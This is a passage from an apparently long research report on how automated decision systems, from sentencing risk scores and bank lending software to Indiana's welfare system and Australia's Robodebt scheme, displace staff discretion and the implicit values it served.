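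The exact share depends on what counts as following the score. For example, a low-risk defendant who would otherwise have gone to prison might get either no jail time or 12 months. Under the four definitions in the appendix, young people's relative chance of incarceration rises by 8 to 16 points, and their sentences become longer by about a fifth to well over a half. Even the smallest of these increases is larger than the actual one.

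Judges in Virginia were able to protect young defendants because the tool's advice was optional. A system that set the sentences itself would have had no basis for making an exception for them, just as GPT-4o's decisions showed no tendency towards sympathy in Posner and Saran's experiment.

When judges departed from the risk score, their departures followed a pattern. The appendix compares defendants who had the same judge, risk score and guidelines sentence, and shows which ones received shorter or longer sentences.

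| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges were lenient towards the young because they noticed signs of low risk that the checklist missed. They built a second risk score from much more of the court data and also controlled for it in the table. This barely changed the figure for young defendants. They conclude that judges were probably pursuing a different goal, in keeping with the long tradition of leniency, rather than misjudging young people's risk.

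This is a reasonable inference, though nobody asked the judges why they had spared particular defendants. The second score was also limited to recorded facts, so it couldn't capture what a judge might learn from talking to a 19-year-old in court. The records also don't show whether leniency came from judges or prosecutors. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, many with a negotiated sentence, so some of the leniency may have come from prosecutors.

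### The cost of the judges' discretion

The final version of the study puts more emphasis on the benefits of following the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) find that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. The appendix gives four versions of this estimate. Average sentences become shorter in all four, and in three of them the chance of incarceration for eligible defendants falls by between 7 and 19 percentage points. In the fourth it rises by about 5 points, because every high-scoring defendant receives the average sentence for people with their score, so hardly any of them go free.

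The people who would have gained were mostly older defendants with low risk scores, whom judges jailed against the tool's advice. Judges could have diverted every low-risk defendant and still been lenient with 19-year-olds who had high scores. The state could also have required judges to follow the tool's recommendations for leniency while leaving them free to show leniency in other cases.

The tool also failed to reduce reoffending, which in theory should have fallen as jail places went to riskier people. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to judges' reluctance to jail the young, since age is one of the best predictors of crime. But the score was a weak predictor anyway. In a randomly chosen pair of defendants, one who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For Stevenson and Doleac's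 own more elaborate score, the figure was 59 per cent.

They suspect that an aversion to jailing teenagers affects many other decisions, including bail, where the official aim is only to prevent misconduct before trial. If so, some of what earlier researchers counted as judges' errors was leniency, and the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York may be overstated.

### Judges who misjudge risk

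But judges do make mistakes, and some of the evidence reviewed in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) would be hard to explain by any hidden value. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what the defendants had done was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 worthless. In Louisiana, sentences became about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost, and the effect was greater for judges who had attended the university. Immigration judges were less likely to rule for an applicant on hot days.

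Proving that a particular judge misjudges risk is harder. Rambachan shows mathematically that if every characteristic of a defendant could affect a judge's preferences, no pattern of decisions would count as evidence of error, because any decision could reflect some preference. The same is true if researchers know nothing about how detained defendants would have behaved.

Rambachan therefore adds two assumptions. The first is that some characteristics, such as a history of missing court, affect only the judge's estimate of risk, while others, such as race, may also affect how the judge wants to treat the defendant. The second is that judges receive cases almost at random, as they do in New York, so the outcomes of people released by other judges can be used to estimate a range for how the detained defendants would have behaved.

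Suppose a judge releases white defendants who have missed court before, and 40 per cent of them miss it again. The same judge detains white defendants with clean records, of whom at most 25 per cent would have missed court. A racial preference can't explain this, because all the defendants are white. Private information can't explain it either if the judge used it well, because the released defendants would then have been less likely to miss court than the detained ones.

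By this test, at least 20 per cent of New York judges made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear. Courthouse News reports the same estimate from the version later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. These judges tended to underestimate the difference between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Other judges may have made mistakes that the test could not detect. The estimate also depends on the assumption about preferences. A judge who knew the risk exactly but went easy on people with a history of missing court, because their lives were chaotic, would still fail the test.

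Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who had failed the test. Automating only their decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants would never make the outcome worse, and could improve it by up to 20 per cent on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people in jail. Automating all their decisions could help or harm, depending on how much weight each of those two things receives, and in some cases the outcome was up to 25 per cent worse.

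### Bad design as the cause

Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of Kleinberg's co-authors, acknowledge that many criminal justice algorithms have disappointed people or done harm. They blame "shoddy construction" rather than automation itself. Builders often forget that the data rarely represent everything a judge knows or is trying to achieve, and that a judge will decide what to do with the prediction. Weak regulation gives builders little reason to be more careful. Ludwig and Mullainathan are still fairly optimistic because they think repairing an algorithm is easier than changing human psychology.

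Virginia's experience supports part of this argument. If the Commission had left age out of the score, or counted youth in the defendant's favour, judges would have had less reason to depart from it. But the tool was reasonably good by the usual technical standard. It predicted reconviction almost as well as the more elaborate score that Stevenson and Doleac built with far more data. If its treatment of young people was a design fault, it lay in what the Commission chose to predict and how the state used the prediction, so a team that checked only the accuracy of its forecasts would not have found it.

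Ludwig and Mullainathan's remedy also requires builders to know what judges are trying to achieve. Leniency towards the young is easy to recognise because it has a long history and every sentencing record includes the defendant's age. Leniency towards people who care for a disabled parent would be much harder to recognise if no court form recorded that responsibility, because the judges' decisions would look inconsistent in the data.

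### Why people override a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations were adding useful information or reintroducing human error. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

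These results undermine the assumption that overrides usually reflect wisdom. But they measure how well judges prevented misconduct, so a judge who knowingly accepted a higher risk out of mercy would also score badly. Evaluations of overrides therefore have the same omitted-payoff problem as evaluations of the original decisions.

Overrides can also be a response to faulty software. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied staff who screened calls about children at risk, using a tool that sometimes displayed the wrong risk score because of a glitch. The staff couldn't see the correct score, but they were less likely to follow the displayed one when it was wrong, so they must have been relying on other information about the family. Someone who analysed only the displayed scores might have concluded that the staff were pursuing an aim of their own.

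Some people override a risk score because they distrust the tool itself. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) examines how criminal court judges' concerns about the legitimacy of risk scores affect their use of the scores in pretrial release decisions. Such an override reflects the judge's view of the tool and may have little to do with the defendant.

To tell these motives apart, researchers need to observe people at work as well as analyse their decisions. Eiermann and colleagues (2026), in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, note that such work has been difficult. As a result, theories of algorithmic government explain fairness across a whole population better than they explain how an individual caseworker uses a score.

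### Prejudice and self-protection

Judges can also depart from a risk score for reasons that few people would defend. The Virginia analysis that found 23 per cent shorter sentences for young defendants also found 13 per cent longer sentences for Black defendants, even after allowing for a risk score that took race into account. Judging the first difference to be mercy and the second to be prejudice depends on moral and legal reasons, such as the belief that a teenager is less to blame than an adult, and not on the sentencing figures. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to discrimination rather than to differences in risk.

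Removing discretion would not necessarily have helped Black defendants in Virginia, because they had higher risk scores on average. In some of Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, full compliance with the tool widened the racial gap, and in others it made no clear difference. Among the judges who responded most to the tool, sentences for Black defendants became about 17 per cent longer relative to those for white defendants after it was introduced. These judges still used discretion. They were more likely to overlook a high score if the defendant was white, and they were lenient towards the young.

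Judges also have careers to protect. After Virginia courts adopted a separate tool for sex offenders, sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent, even though the tool could only recommend longer sentences. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they faced more blame for releasing someone who reoffended than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score gave them a way to defend a lenient sentence if the offender committed another crime. The researchers consider this the most likely explanation for the shorter sentences, though they did not test it directly.

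Albright (2025) found a similar pattern in bail decisions, using a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright attributes this to the recommendation reducing judges' liability for mistakes. If so, some of their earlier harshness came from fear of blame rather than any view about what defendants deserved.

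Judges' fear of blame is also an implicit value. Automating their decisions could remove this motive, along with their leniency towards the young, because an algorithm has no career at risk. But officials would still have to choose the score above which people go to jail, and they might set it low because they also fear bad headlines.

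## Field studies of organisations that handed decisions to software

The judges in the bail and sentencing studies kept the power to decide, but staff in many other workplaces have lost it to software. Researchers have interviewed and observed some of these staff, which is the most direct way to study how organisational change can remove values.

### How discretion leaves the front line

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how information technology transformed large public agencies. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, the officials who deal with individual clients have ample discretion. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, those officials are gone, and the key people are systems analysts and software designers. The Dutch examples include student grants and traffic fines. Bovens and Zouridis think technology has almost perfected how such agencies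 carry out the law, but they ask what should happen to the designers' discretion and how an agency can guarantee fairness in difficult cases.

Suppose officers at a benefits office have always decided for themselves whether to accept a late form. The office then installs software that refuses any form more than 14 days late, so the software's designers now decide these cases in advance, without meeting the claimants. The officers only enter data, and when they leave, the office hires cheaper staff or nobody, so the old role disappears. New recruits never decide a case, so they don't learn to tell a confused claimant from a careless one.

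Automation can also end the informal repair of bad rules, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme removed manual checks. This change is harder to notice. Officers used to make these repairs themselves, for example by ignoring the deadline when the post was slow. Their managers may not have known that the rule needed repair, just as the ministry in Chaigneau and colleagues' model may not know that its manager is making up for a flawed target. Once the repairs end, somebody has to report the problem, but there is no clear place to report it. The officer at the counter can't change the software and may not know who can.

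The legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum call the transfer of a task from one kind of actor to another a *handoff*. They argue that a handoff can change who has power, who is responsible and which values the arrangement serves, even though the organisation may describe the task as unchanged. For example, an office's flowchart could include "Decide whether to accept late forms" both before and after automation, but the officer who used to decide could also listen to an explanation and give one.

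Handing over decisions may also change what people value. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, distinguish judgement from "reckoning", which processes data by calculation and fixed rules. People who exercise judgement use imagination and empathy to work out which values matter as they decide. Reckoning can include a value only if someone has already fixed it as data. Moser and colleagues argue that morality both guides decisions and depends on them, because people keep the ways of settling conflicts that have worked. If an organisation mistakes reckoning for judgement, its morality may become poorer. Lindebaum, Moser and other co-authors later called a similar process the "mechanization of values", drawing on the French thinker Jacques Ellul. If they are right, staff could lose a value simply because they no longer get to practise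 it. These arguments are philosophical, and only fieldwork can show whether staff lose values this way.

### Loan decisions at a German bank

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a German banking group with about 135,000 employees, which they call Main Finance. Its loan consultants had once used software whose recommendations they could ignore. In 2017 the software's supplier launched a version, called CleverLoan in the study, that made the decisions itself for private loans of up to $100,000. During 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the supplier. They also attended meetings and read internal reports.

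One field study illustrates a bank's move to automated loan decisions with a customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant, Sarah, has known him for years. Under the old process, she would notice that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank, but she would approve the loan because of their relationship. Under the new process, she types his details into fixed fields, and the system refuses the loan within a few minutes. She can't add anything else about him, and he can't persuade her by offering to pay more interest.

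The bank made the change partly because online competitors were faster and too many borrowers defaulted. Managers blamed the defaults on the consultants' inconsistent and subjective decisions. The bank also had too few qualified consultants and too many reception staff, whom it preferred to keep. With CleverLoan, it could turn reception staff into consultants. Decisions became almost immediate, defaults fell and profits rose.

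Experienced consultants at the bank had made allowances for a customer's circumstances and felt responsible for the outcome, two values that the bank's profit figures didn't measure. One compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. After the bank handed decisions to software, most felt that the system had downgraded them to data entry assistants. *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace* (Danielsen, 2023) quotes a separate paper on the same bank, in which one employee more or less no longer cared which loans went through. Others described a moral burden from having to give two seemingly identical customers different interest rates without being able to explain why.

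The former reception staff liked the system. They could advise on loans after a short training course, and if a customer disputed a refusal, they could point to the screen and end the discussion. When they didn't understand something, they could ask the supplier by live chat without admitting it to their colleagues. Previously, they might have taken such a question to an experienced consultant. Danielsen also quotes a manager who said that employees would now make nonsense decisions if they had to decide for themselves, because they no longer understood the loan business.

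### A rule that staff could only evade

The lending software CleverLoan revises its criteria as it learns who repays. After the refugee crisis of 2015, its data showed that people who had recently moved to Germany were more likely to default, and it began to refuse anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The supplier's management board had to approve this criterion. The bank's managers and consultants could not see how the system reached its decisions. The decision whether to lend to newcomers had therefore passed from consultants in thousands of branches to the supplier's board.

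Some experienced consultants guessed the rule and worked around it. One described changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two, which the system didn't necessarily check. Another said consultants might outsmart the system when a customer seemed nice, perhaps partly to regain a sense of their own ability. The supplier then introduced software to detect such changes. It usually ignored a single consultant but acted when it found a cluster of changes in one branch.

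Consultants at the bank could still work around the rule informally, but in a worse way. Under the old system, a consultant who openly lent to a newcomer could explain the decision and answer for it. A false entry records no reasons and helps only customers the consultant happens to like. It also hides evidence that the rule is too strict. If the newcomer repays the loan, the records show a repayment by someone who has lived in Germany for two years, so the system gets no data on how reliable newcomers are.

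Consultants also had more time, since the software had taken over the slowest part of their work. Supporters of automation often hope that staff will spend such time on the human side of the job, and some of it did help customers. When CleverLoan reported that a customer had applied for a loan elsewhere, a consultant could offer to combine the customer's debts on better terms. But consultants also told Strich and colleagues that they had more time for cross-selling, such as raising the customer's fear of illness and then suggesting a savings account. The bank wanted to sell the suitable products that CleverLoan proposed, but nothing in the new arrangement gave consultants a similar reason to spend the time listening to customers.

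Much of this evidence comes from staff's memories of a job that had changed up to two years earlier. Experienced consultants had lost status, so they had reason to think well of the past. The researchers didn't interview customers. Staff thought customers accepted a refusal more easily from a machine, which Danielsen interprets as a sign of powerlessness. But some customers may have preferred a refusal that wasn't a judgment of their character. Tim's loan also looks less admirable given that Sarah might have turned down a stranger with the same finances.

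Other banks have kept people more involved in decisions. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found in its own project on lending that several people usually take part in a decision and often intervene actively. Front-desk staff did much more than record data. Main Finance shows what can happen when a bank's managers choose to remove all discretion, which lending software does not require.

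### Salespeople who pretended to comply

*Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) is an ethnographic study of staff at a telecommunications company as it introduced an algorithm that used large datasets to make predictions about customers. Salespeople there hid their disagreement by pretending to go along with the new system, which helped it succeed, whereas some consultants at Main Finance hid theirs by falsifying data.

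The salespeople had relied on personal contact and strong relationships to understand what their customers needed. They disliked the new approach, but they pretended to comply and tried to carry on as before. The specialists who had brought in the algorithm described only its benefits. Salespeople who appeared to be using the system gave its supporters something to praise, and the praise made it harder to say that the system didn't work. The company eventually adopted the technology in full.

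*Make Way for the Algorithms* describes the result as a change in the "regime of knowing", meaning the shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how to learn it and who has the authority to decide. A model's predictions replaced the salespeople's deep knowledge of individual customers. That knowledge had served the official mission by helping the company sell. It had also given each customer somebody who knew them, which is a corollary value. Once the company trusted the model, it had no further use for what the salespeople knew.

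Open opposition might have failed too, and evidence from one company can't settle the question. But at both the bank and the sales department, staff who resisted in secret protected their customers for a while and also kept managers from learning what was wrong with the software. In the benefits office, an officer who quietly entered false dates for late forms would likewise make the 14-day rule appear to work.

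Algorithms sometimes replace existing rules rather than free judgement. *"Rolling Up the Leaf Node" To New Levels of Analysis* reports a ten-month ethnography of a retail technology company where an algorithmic approach was displacing numerical decision procedures that the company's bureaucracy had imposed on a department of more than 200 experts. A researcher who arrived only after the algorithm might have blamed it for existing limits on the experts' judgement.

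### Public agencies in Indiana and the Netherlands

Public agencies have obligations that a bank or a telecommunications company lacks, because a claimant they refuse can't apply to a competitor. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks used interviews and records to reconstruct Indiana's attempt to automate its decisions on food stamps, health cover and cash benefits. In 2006 the state signed a contract worth more than a billion dollars with a group of companies led by IBM. Until then, each caseworker was responsible for particular families. Under the new system, caseworkers took tasks from a shared queue, and a claimant who phoned for help reached whoever was free.

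Before Indiana introduced its new system, caseworkers who knew a family could notice a missing document and sort it out before it did any harm. This help was an implicit value, and it depended on one person following a case from start to finish. Under the new system nobody did, and the state could treat a missing document as a failure to cooperate. Between 2006 and 2008 Indiana refused more than a million applications, 54 per cent more than in the previous three years. It cancelled the contract for the system in 2009.

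The refusals can't all be due to software. The same contract brought in private companies and call centres, and the governor wanted to reduce fraud and spending. A recession also began at the end of 2007, so more people applied. The figure is the total number of refusals, so it doesn't show what share of applicants the state turned away. Eubanks's account is stronger on how people lost their benefits than on how many would have kept them if the state had automated without the other changes.

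Automating decisions can move discretion to people other than the software's designers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, by Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva (2022), reports on 31 months of fieldwork with a Dutch police force that used an algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers passed on the predictions and explained them to colleagues. They couldn't see how the algorithm had reached its results, and they increasingly substituted their own judgement, which gave them an influence nobody had planned. This put accountability at risk, because a patrol officer might not know whether the algorithm or a colleague had chosen the street to watch.

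### Separating software from cuts and new managers

Organisations rarely introduce decision software on its own. Main Finance moved reception staff into skilled jobs at the same time, and Indiana outsourced much of its welfare system. If a benefits office closed its counters to save money, claimants would lose the chance to explain their case in person even if staff still decided every case by hand. To isolate the software's effect, researchers need a similar organisation that made the other changes without the software, or one that introduced it in some branches a year before the others. Stevenson and Doleac could compare defendants in this way because Virginia scored some offenders and not others. None of the workplace studies described here had such a comparison.

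The field studies also cover only a handful of organisations. Researchers tend to study places where something dramatic is happening, and they need permission to enter, which a troubled organisation may refuse. The studies therefore can't show how often automation removes a value, but they can show how it happens. A comparison of average loan decisions would not have revealed that consultants were inventing years of residence, or that newcomers were taking their questions to the supplier.

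### Workplaces that use generative AI

Unlike CleverLoan, a language model could read Tim's whole explanation, but Sarah would be no better off if the bank still didn't let her overrule its answer. Most studies of generative AI so far have instead covered workers who have some say in whether they use it.

For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held workshops between May and July 2025 with 15 people in the United States, Canada and South Korea who design websites and apps or research how people use them. They also interviewed 14 of them individually. In the workshops, participants discussed imaginary situations, such as a manager ordering a team to use AI. They weighed efficiency against developing their own skills and their long-term professional worth. Within their teams, they negotiated who was responsible for work that AI had helped to produce and how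 rigorous it had to be.

Some of the values at stake were between coworkers, such as trust and mutual support. Cha and colleagues found that AI sometimes strengthened ties between coworkers and sometimes exposed tensions. Unlike the loan consultants, these designers could often decline to use a tool or use it only for certain tasks. The study records how they reasoned while their workplaces were adopting AI, so it can't show whether their skills or their trust in each other later declined.

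*How AI Destroys Institutions* cites a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for the person who receives it. Among workers who had received some, 54 per cent came to see the sender as less creative, 49 per cent as less reliable and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. People presumably also think less of colleagues who send them bad work made without AI, so the figures don't isolate the effect of AI. But they suggest that a tool meant to save one person's time can reduce goodwill between colleagues, which no productivity measure would record.

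In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) predicts from observations like these that managers will see plausible output from AI, conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work, and hire fewer people. The organisation will then stop training the next generation of experts. The damage will appear only later, when something breaks and nobody understands how the system came to be built that way. Rohde calls this "capability debt". In this report's terms, training novices is a corollary value of giving them routine work, and it disappears when software does that work.

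The evidence for each part of this chain varies. Rohde cites a randomised trial from 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers worked on their own large projects. They were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The models of the time made little use of the programmers' unwritten knowledge of their projects. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The trial's more lasting lesson may be that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool is helping them.

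The evidence about hiring is weaker. Microsoft cut about 3 per cent of its workforce in May 2025, and Salesforce said that AI had reduced some of its hiring needs, but Rohde acknowledges that such examples don't prove that AI replaced workers one for one. No researcher in these studies followed novices long enough to see what they failed to learn. Better models could make the prediction less worrying, because an organisation may not need a skill that software reliably supplies, but it would still need people who understand the work well enough to notice when the software is pursuing the wrong aim.

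### Are institutions possible without people?

*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, makes the strongest general claim, that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. Hartzog and Silbey think AI does this damage even when nobody misuses it.

They argue that an institution loses expertise and isolates its people when it replaces staff with AI. Employees normally pass knowledge to their successors and adapt it to new circumstances, which stops when AI replaces them. The remaining staff lose their skills when the AI is right and spend their time correcting it when it is wrong. People also deal with each other less, so they get less practice at handling disagreement and gradually lose their sense of a common purpose.

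Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI removes the moments when someone might reflect or object. If software selects which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn only that the cost has gone up, not whether there was a good reason. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Petrov disobeyed orders by not passing on the warning, which turned out to be a system error. They say an AI system can't challenge a bad order as Petrov did, because it has nothing at stake and no standing in the hierarchy.

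Main Finance fits parts of this account. Its newcomers learned from a chat window instead of colleagues, and its consultants had to announce decisions under rules they couldn't see. Yet the bank became more profitable, and nobody measured whether the public trusted it less. Some of Hartzog and Silbey's premises have also become less plausible, such as their claim that AI systems rarely generate truly original ideas, though the example of Petrov doesn't depend on it. An institution could design software to raise objections, but someone would still need the authority and courage to act on them.

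Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he thinks they compare AI with institutions as they ought to be and neglect ways AI might ease existing failures. A review of the exchange in Jotwell cites his example of people who can't afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect help from AI may be no help at all.

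Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time. But they doubt that rules for using AI responsibly would survive the pressure to make money or finish work quickly. Paul Horwitz, who wrote the Jotwell review, thinks people's commitment to institutional roles was already weakening. He mentions the New York Times in 2020, when reporters demanded a say over the separate opinion pages and the publisher gave in. On this view, AI speeds up a decline that has other causes, so banning it would not restore what institutions have lost.

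Perlman's question is the right one to ask about the German bank, but it can be only partly answered. The bank had records of defaults from before CleverLoan, so its managers could see that the software did better than the consultants. It had no record of how often consultants had made fair allowances for a customer or merely favoured a friend. Institutions are least likely to have a baseline for their secondary values, which makes both losses and improvements hard to prove.

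In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They claim that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and clerks can refuse to carry out a cruel policy. If AI does the work, this reason weakens, even if no AI system rebels, and competition may push every institution to automate further. The argument is a prediction about a degree of automation that no field study has observed. Many states support retired people although they no longer work, but this is only a partial counterexample, because retired people vote and workers expect to retire. It doesn't show how a state would treat a population whose work it no longer needed.

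## Official inquiries into automated benefits and exam grades

Official inquiries and regulators' reports on automated benefits and exam grades record what each system was for, what people had done before it was introduced and, in some cases, who objected. Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, and they can often compel officials to hand over documents and explain their actions. Field researchers need an organisation's permission to enter, and many leave before the results of a change are known.

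### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to late 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It looked for people who had declared less income than their employers had reported to the tax office. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. (All sums in this case are in Australian dollars.)

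*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's copy of the overview from a Royal Commission's final report, describes how staff did this work before Robodebt. The Department of Human Services already compared the two sets of income figures, but it treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person to see whether there was a simple explanation, and asked the employer for more precise pay records if there wasn't. The department might then raise a debt.

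Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, and was later extended to more recent years. It treated each discrepancy as a debt unless the recipient could explain it. Recipients had to go online and account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't reply, or the system didn't accept their explanation, the system spread the income their employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and used the result to calculate how much benefit they should have received each fortnight.

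This method creates false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose someone is unemployed for the first half of the year and earns $1,800 a fortnight in the second half. They claim benefit only while unemployed, and they truthfully report no earnings. In a simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Amount per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
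|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $1,800 |
| Averaged earnings | $900 | $900 |
| Benefit received | $550 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $550 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $150 | $150 |

The person received the right amount, but averaging makes it look as though they were overpaid $400 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,200. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, for a total of $5,720. By the same arithmetic, the person could have claimed $150 a fortnight while working, but the scheme looked only for overpayments.

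An expert who reported to the Royal Commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings were unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The law required the department to use people's actual income in each fortnight so that it could help them when their income was low.

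### What the compliance officers had provided

A compliance officer who phoned the person in the example would soon have learned that the person had started work halfway through the year. Such calls also gave people a hearing before the government accused them of anything, and this corollary value was lost when the department stopped calling. MIT Sloan Management Review also lists compassion and respect among the values that staff had been able to weigh in individual cases.

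The department meant to reduce this contact because the savings depended on doing so. It left the compliance division's phone number off its letters to force people to respond online, and it told compliance officers to send callers to the website. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week, whereas officers had previously reviewed 20,000 files a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with.

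The department's mission was to pay people what the law entitled them to, and Robodebt failed at that by raising false debts. It therefore does not fit the simplest version of the claim about automation, in which software achieves the official mission and sacrifices everything else. The phone call had served both accuracy and fairness, so both suffered when it was removed. The scheme's goal was narrower than the department's mission. It was to recover as much money as possible at low cost.

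The scheme failed at that as well. By 2019 it had identified an estimated 734,000 overpayments worth $2 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The government later refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. These sums don't measure how much of the debt was false, because they cover every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and some of those people had probably been overpaid. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme cost the government a net $565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, but that estimate predates the latest compensation.

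### Other explanations for Robodebt

Robodebt's rule could do harm without any software. In 2015, before the online system existed, department staff handled cases manually but still used the tax office's figures to raise a debt if the person didn't respond. With automation, the department could easily apply that rule to hundreds of thousands of people, usually without an official checking whether the debt was real.

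Politics also contributed to Robodebt. The government had promised to control spending, and the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission saw the scheme as a product of the view that people on benefits are a burden on the taxpayer. Ministers who held that view might have found another harsh way to recover money.

Officials also hid the scheme's main flaw. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and cleared four of them of corrupt conduct. It found that one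 official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled other officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that in 2017 another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman's report that year concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

Some staff objected. The Canberra Times reports that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired in mid-2017. Riotact (2023) quotes a former employee who told the Royal Commission that staff at one service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair from the first day. Kulveit and colleagues argue that clerks like these can restrain a cruel state by refusing to cooperate. But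 the debts no longer depended on staff cooperation.

The department ignored other warnings too. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging did not prove that anyone owed money. The department corrected those cases and carried on averaging, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that a pilot would have helped to expose the faulty proxy, but the department did run pilots in 2015. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have expected the system to average the incomes of most of the others. It launched the online system without properly evaluating the results.

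The scheme ended after two people challenged it in the Federal Court in 2019. In September the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on averaged income alone.

### Compensation and reform

The government settled a class action in 2020 and paid out about $112 million in 2022. The victims' lawyers appealed, partly because the Royal Commission had since revealed that officials tried to mislead earlier investigations. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people affected by the scheme had registered for a share. That is an average of $3,800 per registered person. The judge described the officials responsible as insulated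 and detached from the consequences of their actions.

Services Australia expects fixed payments to reach people between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Those who asked for an individual assessment of the harm they suffered will wait until at least mid-2028. The money will not count as income when the government calculates benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

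The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) makes 57 recommendations. Several would restore what the scheme had removed, such as face-to-face help for vulnerable people and genuine consultation with frontline staff when designing programmes. The commission also asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, which the government was still working on in 2026. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that ministers listed the framework among their AI priorities that July. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (Chaney, 2026) reports that the member of parliament Kate Chaney put forward a bill of her own in September, and that a government spokesperson replied that consultations were continuing.

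### Aged care assessments without an override

By then Australia had another automated system under investigation. Since November 2025, software has decided how much support older people get to live at home. ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes it as a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels. The official aim was to simplify assessment and replace three separate arrangements with one.

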